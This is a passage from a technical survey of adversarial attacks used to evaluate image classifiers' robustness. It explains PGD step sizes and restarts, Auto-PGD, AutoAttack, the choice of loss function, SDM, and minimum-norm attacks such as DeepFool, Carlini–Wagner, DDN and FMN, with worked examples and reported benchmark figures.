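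Additional starts make the attack more effective. The paper's adversarially trained digit classifier kept 93.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD with one start and 90.4% with 20 starts. With 100 steps, the figures were 91.8% and 89.3%. Accuracy can fall even when the loss differs little between starts, because a small difference is enough to change the predicted label of an image close to the boundary, and a test set of thousands of images contains many of those.

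*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier had 57.2% accuracy under a 100-step attack without restarts. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, which needed up to 100,000 gradients per image, and reduced the accuracy to 52.9%. He tested only 1,000 images, for which the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the choice of images may explain part of the drop.

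Restarts diversify a search but take a lot of computation. An alternative is to aim each run at a different wrong class. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), nine such runs gave a lower robust accuracy than five random restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on photographs. Nine runs take more computation than five, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but some of the gaps exceeded 10 percentage points.

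The attacker can also save steps by stopping as soon as the classifier gets an image wrong. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) criticises the common practice of giving every image the same number of steps, because some images are far harder to attack than others. It recommends giving the hardest images lower priority when the total number of steps is limited.

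### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

The step size α and the number of steps T have to be chosen together. After T steps, each pixel value has moved by at most T·α, so an attack that starts from the original image can use its whole budget only if T·α is at least ε. In the two-pixel example, four steps of 0.1 reach (0.4, 0.1), where the margin is 0.19. The attack fails even though every step went in the best direction, but it succeeds with six steps of the same size.

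A random start can increase the distance a value has to travel to as much as 2ε, because the value may start at −ε and need to reach +ε. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with seven steps of 2 levels at ε = 8, which cover 14 of the 16 levels between the two limits. Their hardest test used 20 steps of 2 levels, enough to cover that range two and a half times.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to one pixel level and used

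T = min(ε + 4, 1.25ε)

| Budget ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Steps T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The rule is a heuristic, chosen to let the attack reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation. It leaves little room for changes of direction, because each step the wrong way takes another step to undo. At ε = 8, a pixel value can take one wrong step and still reach its limit, but at ε = 4 a single wrong step keeps it from getting there. The rule also ties the number of steps to the budget, so comparing its results at ε = 4 and ε = 16 means comparing a 5-step attack with a 20-step one.

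Another common choice is α = ε/T, which divides the budget evenly among the steps. A pixel value then reaches its limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step, and each reversal leaves it short by 2α. Increasing T makes the path follow the gradient more closely but does not lengthen it. If the steps add up to less than the budget, PGD can be weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested neural networks on tabular cybersecurity data, with budgets of up to 0.30. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a feature by at most 0.10. Averaged over the budgets, a phishing-site detector's accuracy was 72.5% under PGD and 61.0% under FGSM. PGD became the stronger attack once its step size was 0.05 or more. The same arithmetic applies to images.

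With a fixed α that does not depend on T, each extra step increases the distance the attack can cover. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical recent setting of 20 steps of 0.25ε from a uniform random start, with three restarts when measuring accuracy. The steps add up to 5ε, and on small pictures of clothing the loss levelled off before the last step. However, the attack cannot settle when α is fixed. In the two-pixel example, v should be 0.1, but with steps of 0.25 it jumps between 0 and 0.25 for as long as the attack runs.

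If the step size shrinks, the early steps can cover the distance and the later ones can make finer adjustments. With steps of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the example moves to (1, 1), (1, 0.5), (1, 0.25) and (1, 0.125). It crosses the boundary at the second step and ends at a margin of −0.409, slightly better than with four equal steps. The step sizes must still add up to the distance the example needs to move, and steps of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on never add up to 1.

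No single step size α suits every model. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that, in a search over step sizes, 0.01 (about 2.6 pixel levels) worked better than 0.005 or 0.02, and that smaller budgets typically needed smaller steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the best step size and the necessary number of steps differ substantially between defences.

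### Checking that the attack has finished

Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the attack's success against the number of steps and adding steps until the curve is flat. The number needed is generally proportional to ε/α. A quicker check is to double the number of steps and see whether the results improve.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe an automatic test of whether the attack on each image has finished. They record the best loss found so far at every step and compute the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps. If it is 1% or more, they treat the attack as unfinished and increase the step size or the number of steps. They cite two published defences whose original evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

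When the curve is flat, more steps of the same size will not help, but a different step size might. Croce and Hein ran PGD with seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, for 1,000 steps each on four adversarially trained models. Except with extremely small step sizes, the loss levelled off after a few steps, at a lower value than a better attack reached. All of these runs would have passed the doubling test well before step 1,000.

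The result also depends on which image the program returns. Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example uses α = 1. The first step leads to (1, 1), where the margin is 0.4. The second leads to (1, 0), where it is −0.4, the third leads back to (1, 1), and so on. A program that returns the last image therefore succeeds only when T is even, while one that returns the best image succeeds whenever T is at least 2. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used software libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image, even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

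Step counts are a poor basis for comparing different attacks because some attacks need extra passes through the network at each step or include restarts. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes, called queries, and keeps the best image found at any step. By this count, a 100-step run of BIM uses about 200 queries, and 20 restarts of it use about 4,000.

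### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, chooses the step size during the attack, so the user sets only the number of steps, N. The attack starts with large steps to explore the whole box, then moves to small ones to refine the best image found.

The initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the box. From any starting point, a sign step of that size followed by clipping sends every pixel value with a nonzero derivative to one of its limits. To soften these jumps, the attack adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move:

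z = Clip(x_k + η · sign(∇J(x_k, y)))

x_{k+1} = Clip(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

Here η is the current step size, and z is where an ordinary PGD step would land. Suppose ε = 8 and the last update moved a pixel from its original value to +8. If the sign now flips, an ordinary step of 16 would send it all the way to −8. With momentum, it goes to 8 − 12 + 2 = −2. (Attackers also use momentum to help perturbations transfer to other models.)

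At fixed checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For N = 100, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- **Too few improvements:** fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
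- **No new best:** the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not risen since then.

The 75% rule catches an attack that keeps overshooting, such as the two-pixel attack with α = 1, in which only every other step helps. The rule about the highest loss catches longer cycles, such as one in which the loss rises for three steps and drops back on the fourth. In that cycle, 75% of the steps are improvements, although the attack makes no progress.

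After halving the step size, Auto-PGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. Small steps only reach nearby images, so it makes sense to start from the best one found. At ε = 8, if the attack halves its step size at every checkpoint, the step size falls from 16 levels to 1 by step 70. Auto-PGD outputs the best image it found rather than the last one.

The checkpoints depend on N, so a 100-step run differs from the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run. The longer run keeps its initial step size for at least 220 steps, and its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. A loss curve from one long run therefore understates what a shorter run could have achieved, which is easy to overlook when using the curve to choose N.

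Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. On the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single setting, ε/4 with momentum. Auto-PGD's main benefit is reliability, since the best fixed step size varied from model to model and a poor choice could make the attack much weaker. Fixed-step PGD won mainly on models with gradient masking, where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such a large step acts as a kind of informed random search, which can succeed where misleading gradients cause an attack with smaller steps to fail.

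### AutoAttack

The same paper combines Auto-PGD with other methods into AutoAttack, an ensemble with no settings to tune. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, then runs it toward each of nine wrong classes with a different loss. It adds FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The gradient-based runs take 100 steps each, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, it gave 52.84%, while the model's developers had reported 52.81% using 180 restarts of 200 steps. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, now uses it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis,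 Melis and colleagues (2026) object that it tests only one budget at a time, uses a fixed amount of computation and doesn't show how close its result is to the true worst case.

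## Choosing the loss that the attack climbs

An attack's steps follow the gradient of a loss, and with the wrong loss, even a large number of steps may barely lower the classifier's accuracy. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100-step PGD on a CIFAR-10 classifier several times, changing only the loss. The classifier's accuracy was 81.30% without an attack, 79.12% when the attack used cross-entropy, and 40.07% when it used the margin. According to Cinà and colleagues, most gradient attacks now use cross-entropy, the margin or a ratio based on the margin.

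### Vanishing cross-entropy gradients

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇J = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

For the husky photograph with logits 4, 3 and 0, the weights are −0.28 for husky, 0.27 for malamute and 0.01 for airliner. The weights shrink as the model becomes more confident. If every logit is 10 times as large, the weights for husky and malamute each have a magnitude of about 0.000045.

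In exact arithmetic this would not matter to an L∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But computers usually run networks in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. If every logit is 200 times as large (800, 600 and 0), the probability of malamute is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the computer rounds to zero. Every weight is then zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack does not move.

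Multiplying all logits by the same positive number never changes which one is highest. The scaled model therefore gives every image the same label as before and is just as easy to fool. It only looks more robust, so the scaling is a form of gradient masking.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on the same classifier that Yu and colleagues later used. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the robustness estimate much more accurate. Another CIFAR-10 model in their study had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.49% with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

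Yu and colleagues' attack rescales the logits automatically. Before computing each gradient, it divides them by the gap between the two highest, which turns 800, 600 and 0 back into 4, 3 and 0. With this change, the cross-entropy attack reduced their classifier's accuracy to 40.15%, almost as low as the margin loss did.

### Losses based on the margin

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed:

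M(x, y) = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

Many papers call it the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who used it in an attack in 2017. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) explains that it is negative for a correct prediction and zero or positive for an error. Its gradient always gives the true class a weight of −1 and the leading wrong class a weight of +1, so it does not shrink as the model becomes more confident.

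The value of the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎:

DLR(x, y) = (max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the husky, this loss is (3 − 4)/(4 − 0) = −0.25, and multiplying every logit by 200 doesn't change it. The loss requires at least three classes and lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image.

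| Loss | Same if a constant is added to all logits | Same if all logits are multiplied by a positive constant | Sign shows whether the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Yes | No | No |
| Margin | Yes | No | Yes |
| DLR | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DLR has the most invariances, but it is not always the strongest loss. On Croce and Hein's 43 models, the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) compared the same losses on 25 models using 100 steps of ordinary PGD. The margin loss beat DLR on all 25 models and cross-entropy on 22. The results may differ because Croce and Hein's set included several defences that mask gradients, against which a scale-free loss helps most.

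Cross-entropy was stronger than DLR against all nine randomised defences that Croce and Hein tested. These models can label the same image differently on each run, so an attack has to lower the true class's score well beyond the point where the label first changes.

No single loss is best in every case, so Antoniou and colleagues switched losses during the run. They used 50 steps on cross-entropy and 50 on DLR, which gave lower robust accuracy on all 25 models than 100 steps on any single loss. On the four ImageNet models, robust accuracy was 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points lower than with the best single loss. Switching from the margin loss to DLR made almost no difference, presumably because the two are similar.

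### One run for each wrong class

The margin loss follows whichever wrong class is currently ahead, and that class may be one the attack can never reach. Suppose an attacker can change a single pixel value by δ, between −1 and 1, and there are two wrong classes, A and B:

z_A − z_y = −0.6 + 0.4δ

z_B − z_y = −0.6 − 0.8δ

Only B can overtake the true class, which happens when δ is below −0.75. If the attack starts at a positive δ, A is ahead of B, so the attack climbs to δ = 1, where the margin loss is −0.2 and the label is still correct. Further steps cannot help because any move away from δ = 1 lowers the loss. If the attack starts at a negative δ, it climbs toward B and succeeds. An attack with two random starts therefore succeeds 75% of the time, while an attack with two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeeds.

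Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) use an example of this kind to motivate the MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. The attack runs PGD on z_t − z_y for each wrong class t in turn and counts any wrong label as a success. They prove that if the model is linear within the budget, one run per wrong class always finds the best perturbation.

Real networks are not linear, but adversarially trained photo classifiers are often close to linear near their training images. On the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, 180 ordinary PGD runs of 1,000 steps gave a robust accuracy of 44.51%. Twenty runs toward each of the nine wrong classes, which use the same number of gradients, gave 44.05%. On the digit classifier from the same group, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, giving 88.21% against 88.43% for the targeted runs. Gowal and colleagues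 found that this model was far from linear around its images, so varying the starting point helped more than varying the target.

ImageNet has too many classes to target one by one, but the attacker can restrict the attack to the wrong classes with the highest logits. Targeting only the top two was stronger than ordinary PGD with the same computation on all three ImageNet models that Gowal and colleagues tested. A defended network with added noise-filtering layers looked more robust than the standard version under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

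For its nine targeted runs, AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR:

(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because, with the original one, the loss for a target that is the third-highest class would be (z₍₃₎ − z₍₁₎)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), which is always −1 and so has zero gradient.

### High loss without an error

Even when the gradient of cross-entropy has not vanished, following it can lead to an image that is still classified correctly, because cross-entropy is only a proxy for misclassification. With ten classes, an image with a loss below 0.69 is always classified correctly and one with a loss above 2.30 is always misclassified, but an image with a loss in between may be either.

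Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example from a ten-class model, with two perturbed versions of one image within a budget of 8/255:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the leading wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Probability of the other eight classes together | 49.51% | 7.81% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
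| Margin loss | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| Label | Correct | Wrong |

In version 1, the probability taken from the true class is spread over so many other classes that none of them overtakes the true class, whereas in version 2 most of that probability goes to one class. Liu and colleagues call images like version 1 "high-loss non-adversarial examples".

The gradient weights show how an attack ends up there. At version 1, only 29% of the weight that cross-entropy gives to the wrong classes goes to the leading one, and the rest goes to eight classes that are further behind. Dividing the logits by the gap between the top two, as Yu and colleagues do, would raise that share to 63%. This may explain why their method also gains two or three points on many adversarially trained models. They attribute those gains to smaller rounding errors, but rounding should matter little when the logits are this moderate.

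More steps cannot solve the problem if the image with the highest cross-entropy within the budget is still classified correctly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs an example with two input values where exactly maximizing cross-entropy leaves the predicted label correct, but exactly maximizing the margin produces an error.

The problem affects a small share of images, which Liu and colleagues put at 1.5% to 3%. They found 190 CIFAR-10 images on which the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and PGD did not. PGD's failed versions of these images had a cross-entropy loss 0.105 higher on average than the Carlini–Wagner attack's successful ones. Attacking with the margin loss also misses some images. On a ResNet-34, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 1.57% of images that PGD missed, but PGD succeeded on 1.84% that the Carlini–Wagner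 attack missed.

### Sequential Difference Maximization

Liu and colleagues designed their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), to maximise P_τ − P_y, the probability of the leading wrong class τ minus that of the true class y. They argue that maximising this difference directly tends to trap the attack in a local optimum, so they divide the run into stages with different losses. Each stage starts from the image that the previous one produced.

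1. Stage 1 lowers the probability of the true class, using the loss −P_y.
2. Stage 2 raises the difference P_τ − P_y.
3. Stages 3 to 5 also push down the third-, fourth- and fifth-highest probabilities in turn, which leaves more for the leading wrong class.

While the image is still correctly classified, the loss in stage n, from the second stage onward, is essentially

(P_τ − P_y) / (P_τ − P₍ₙ₎)

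where P₍ₙ₎ is the n-th highest probability. The numerator is negative, so lowering P₍ₙ₎ enlarges the denominator and raises the loss. In stage 2, P₍₂₎ is P_τ itself, and the denominator is just a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Once the label is wrong, the denominator takes another form, so that lowering P₍ₙ₎ still raises the loss. After stage 5, a new cycle begins with stage 1. A 500-step run has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps in each stage.

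SDM is more similar to PGD than it may appear. The gradient of −P_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by P_y, so the two gradients have the same signs, and under an L∞ budget stage 1 takes the same steps as BIM. SDM thus starts with cross-entropy and then switches to a loss based on a difference between classes, much like the attack of Antoniou and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues did not include in their comparison. Because it works with probabilities, SDM should also be vulnerable to vanishing gradients on very confident models.

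Liu and colleagues tested SDM on two networks and three datasets, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and SDM took 500 steps, and Auto-PGD took 50 steps from each of 10 starts. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over four versions of adversarial training. These rates include images that the model misclassified without any attack.

| Network and dataset | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Auto-PGD | SDM |
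|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 72.3 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-34, Mini-ImageNet | 74.7 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 80.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 52.0 | 56.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 73.2 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Mini-ImageNet | 74.1 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 |

SDM leads PGD and Auto-PGD by about 4 to 5 points, but it leads the Carlini–Wagner attack by only 1.4 to 2.6 points. Much of its advantage over PGD therefore comes from no longer relying on cross-entropy alone. Results from an earlier paper on the method, *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), support this, since SDM led Auto-PGD by an average of 2.80 points when Auto-PGD used cross-entropy and 1.57 points when it used DLR.

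The 2026 paper states that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget, but its results for a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training contradict this. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD had a higher success rate than SDM at L∞ budgets of 16/255 and above (92.93% against 92.63% at 16/255) and at L2 budgets of 1.5 and above (93.12% against 92.59% at 1.5). On CIFAR-100, Auto-PGD was stronger from 20/255 in L∞ and from 2.0 in L2. These differences are small, and both attacks succeed on more than 92% of images at such budgets. SDM's advantage is clearest at small budgets, where the model still classifies more images correctly.

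SDM was also 0.25 points weaker on average than the full AutoAttack ensemble, though it needed only 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the ensemble's average success rate by 0.41 points. SDM is therefore more useful within AutoAttack than as a substitute for it when calculating a final robustness figure.

Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, with no theory to justify them, and this is the main limitation they acknowledge. A new architecture or dataset may need different values. They also tuned these numbers on some of the models and datasets they later used to compare SDM with other attacks, which may have favoured SDM slightly. With 50 steps in total, the four ways they tried of dividing the steps differed by less than 0.1 points on any model, but with only 10 steps a poor division did as much as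 5 points worse.

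## Searching for the smallest perturbation that works

PGD, AutoAttack and SDM all work within a fixed budget ε, so they return only success or failure for each image. A minimum-norm attack returns the size of the smallest perturbation it finds that makes the classifier mislabel the image.

### Accuracy at every budget

Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five images finds L∞ distances of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12 levels, where 0 means that the classifier already mislabels the clean image. An image withstands a budget if its distance is greater than ε. Accuracy is therefore 80% with no attack, 60% at ε = 2, 40% at ε = 4 and 20% at ε = 8. In general,

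ρ(ε) = (number of images with distance greater than ε) / (number of images)

Plotting ρ against ε gives the model's accuracy curve. An attack can only overestimate the distances, so the measured curve can lie above the true one but never below it.

A curve of accuracy against ε is better when it is unclear which ε matters, or when comparing two models. The models' accuracy can fall at different rates as ε grows, so their curves can cross. Scionis and colleagues found that moving ε away from RobustBench's reference value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the L2 ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking.

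Accuracy at a single perturbation budget doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. At an L2 budget of 1.5 (with pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, as for all L2 norms in this section), an undefended digit classifier kept 40.8% accuracy and the adversarially trained one of Mądry and colleagues kept 67.3%. At a budget of 2.0, they kept 9.2% and 38.6%. The gap between the models barely changed, but the undefended classifier lost about three quarters of the accuracy it had at 1.5.

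A fixed budget is the better choice when only one ε counts, as in a benchmark with a set threat model, or when the attacker wants a confident error rather than a marginal one. A minimum-norm attack uses most of its steps to refine distances, which is unnecessary for images whose distance is far from ε. Even so, it does not necessarily need more queries. Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks into ensembles that, with 4,000 queries, matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences in L2, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In L∞ the ensembles matched or beat it on at most 10 of the 13.

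### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the case in which the exact answer is known. If a two-class model is linear, the boundary between the classes is a flat surface, and the shortest way across it is a straight line at right angles. With m for the margin, this perturbation is

r = −(m / ‖∇m‖₂²) · ∇m

and its length is m/‖∇m‖₂, the margin divided by its slope. A real network is not linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear at the current image, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats the calculation from there. It stops when the label changes. The user sets neither a step size nor a budget, because the margin and its gradient determine how far each step goes. For two classes this is a form of Newton's method, which finds the zero of a function by following its tangent.

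The two-pixel classifier from the section on many small steps has the margin

m(u, v) = 0.6 − u − 0.2v + v²

At the start, the margin is 0.6 and its gradient is (−1, −0.2), with squared length 1.04. The first step is (0.6/1.04) · (1, 0.2), which reaches about (0.577, 0.115). The margin there would be zero if the linear approximation were exact, but it is 0.013 because of the v² term. The gradient at this point is (−1, 0.031), and the second step reaches (0.590, 0.115), at a distance of 0.601 from the original. The margin is now about 0.0000002.

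The margin is still positive, so the classifier still gives the correct label. More steps would not help in this example, because every step leaves a margin equal to the square of the change in v, which is never negative. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. This overshoot moves the image to (0.602, 0.117), where the margin is −0.012.

| Attack | Steps | Final position | L2 distance | Margin |
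|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.40 |
| BIM, first success | 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.79 | −0.14 |
| DeepFool with overshoot | 2 | (0.602, 0.117) | 0.61 | −0.012 |
| Shortest possible | | (0.592, 0.054) | 0.595 | 0 |

The comparison is a little unfair to FGSM and BIM because they work within an L∞ budget. DeepFool also has an L∞ version, which divides the margin by the L1 norm of the gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount. In the example, it takes three steps and ends at an L∞ distance of 0.66, compared with 0.75 for BIM's first success. The shortest possible L∞ distance is 0.59. DeepFool misses it because its first step raises v to 0.5, and each later step moves toward the boundary nearest the current point without accounting for the total distance from the original.

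With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class and moves toward the nearest, which may not be the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose an image is classified as husky. The malamute logit is 1 below the husky logit, and the difference between them has a gradient of length 2. The airliner logit is 4 below, with a gradient of length 10. Dividing each gap by its gradient length gives estimated distances of 0.5 and 0.4, so DeepFool moves toward airliner. To make this comparison, it has to compute the gradients of all the logits it considers at every step.

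Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually fooled the network in fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues. DeepFool took about 1 second per image, while L-BFGS took over 50. FGSM's perturbations were about five times as large as DeepFool's. The researchers used a single ε for FGSM across the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so most images were perturbed far more than necessary.

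DeepFool's weakness is that it stops at the first error. When Rony and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 38.3% under DeepFool but 0.2% or less under two slower attacks. On the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy at a budget of 1.5 was 93.1% under DeepFool, about 26 points higher than under all three attacks combined. DeepFool is useful for quickly estimating distances on ordinary networks, but it can badly overstate robustness.

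### L-BFGS and the Carlini–Wagner attack

An attack that keeps improving after the first error has to balance a small perturbation against a wrong label. The oldest method is to minimise a weighted sum of the two objectives. Szegedy and colleagues minimised c‖δ‖ plus the cross-entropy loss for a target class, and searched for the value of c that gave the misclassified image closest to the original. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, their perturbations changed pixel values by a root mean square of about 1.7 levels. The attack is now mainly of historical interest, but the one that replaced it has the same structure.

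Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the sum and changed nearly everything else. In its non-targeted form, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), −κ)

where m is the margin and κ is the confidence the attacker wants, normally zero. They replaced cross-entropy after testing seven loss functions, among which it did worst. Its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near a clean image and about 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial one, so no single c could balance it against the distance throughout a run.

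They also changed the variables. An attack on pixel values has to clip them, and clipping interferes with optimisers that carry over information from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value, on the 0-to-1 scale, as

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w_i gives a valid pixel. The attack can then adjust w freely with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step size for each variable from its past gradients.

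Each step follows the gradient of the whole sum. While the label is correct, the margin term pushes the image toward the boundary and the distance term pulls it back toward the original. If κ is zero, the margin term becomes constant once the label is wrong, so only the distance term still moves the image. The image then drifts back across the boundary, so a run tends to oscillate around the boundary.

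The constant c sets the balance between the two terms of the sum. In the two-pixel example with c = 1, the sum is smallest at (0.5, 0.05), where the margin is still 0.09, so the attack fails however many steps it takes. With any c above about 1.18, the sum is smallest at the closest point of the boundary. A very large c has the same solution in theory, but on a real network it makes the first steps move toward the easiest error regardless of distance, and the attack may end at a point further from the original image.

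The right c also differs between images. Rony and colleagues found that the best values for a set of digit images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000. The attack therefore runs a binary search, raising c after a failure, lowering it after a success, and restarting the optimization each time. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image. Most of these steps were a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

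Their original experiments were all targeted. They considered a single non-targeted run a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. The new attacks needed more computation, but they succeeded on every image even against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

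### DDN and FMN

The attack of Rony and colleagues, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), removes the constant c. It keeps the length of the perturbation as a separate number, the radius, and changes it by a simple rule. One step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and scale it to a fixed length α.
2. Add it to the current perturbation.
3. If the current image already fools the classifier, shrink the radius by 5%. Otherwise, enlarge it by 5%.
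4. Stretch or shrink the new perturbation so that its length equals the radius.
5. Clip to valid pixels and round to whole levels.

The gradient decides only the direction and the label decides only the length. At the end, the attack returns the shortest perturbation that worked.

The radius starts at 1, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. In the two-pixel example, with 100 steps and no rounding, the first step enlarges the radius to 1.05 and already causes an error. The attack then shrinks the radius at every step while the direction settles, reaching a distance of 0.597 at step 12, which is shorter than DeepFool's result. Step 13 fails at 0.567, and step 14 succeeds at 0.596, within 0.2% of the shortest possible distance. One enlargement and one reduction multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the search moves slightly closer to the original with each such pair.

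DDN normally takes 100, 300 or 1,000 steps, and the 5% change in radius per step is based on the 100-step setting. A hundred reductions of 5% take the radius from 1 to about 0.006, or 1.5 pixel levels, which is small enough to find an error caused by changing one pixel value by a single level. With 20 steps, the radius can't fall below 0.36 or rise above 2.65. Some digits need a change larger than 2.65, which probably explains why 20-step DDN succeeded on only 82% of digits in a later comparison.

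*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to other norms with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). Until FMN finds a misclassified input, it sets the radius using DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. After that, it enlarges and shrinks the radius as DDN does, but by a percentage that falls during the run, which reduces the oscillation. It also uses the gradient of the margin instead of cross-entropy and allows the perturbation to be shorter than the radius.

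Pintor and colleagues ran FMN for 1,000 steps, but far fewer were usually enough. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the non-targeted attack came within 10% of its final distance after 7 to 85 queries, depending on the model and the norm. One digit classifier needed 631 queries under the L1 norm, so the number has to be checked for each model.

### How extra steps shrink the perturbation

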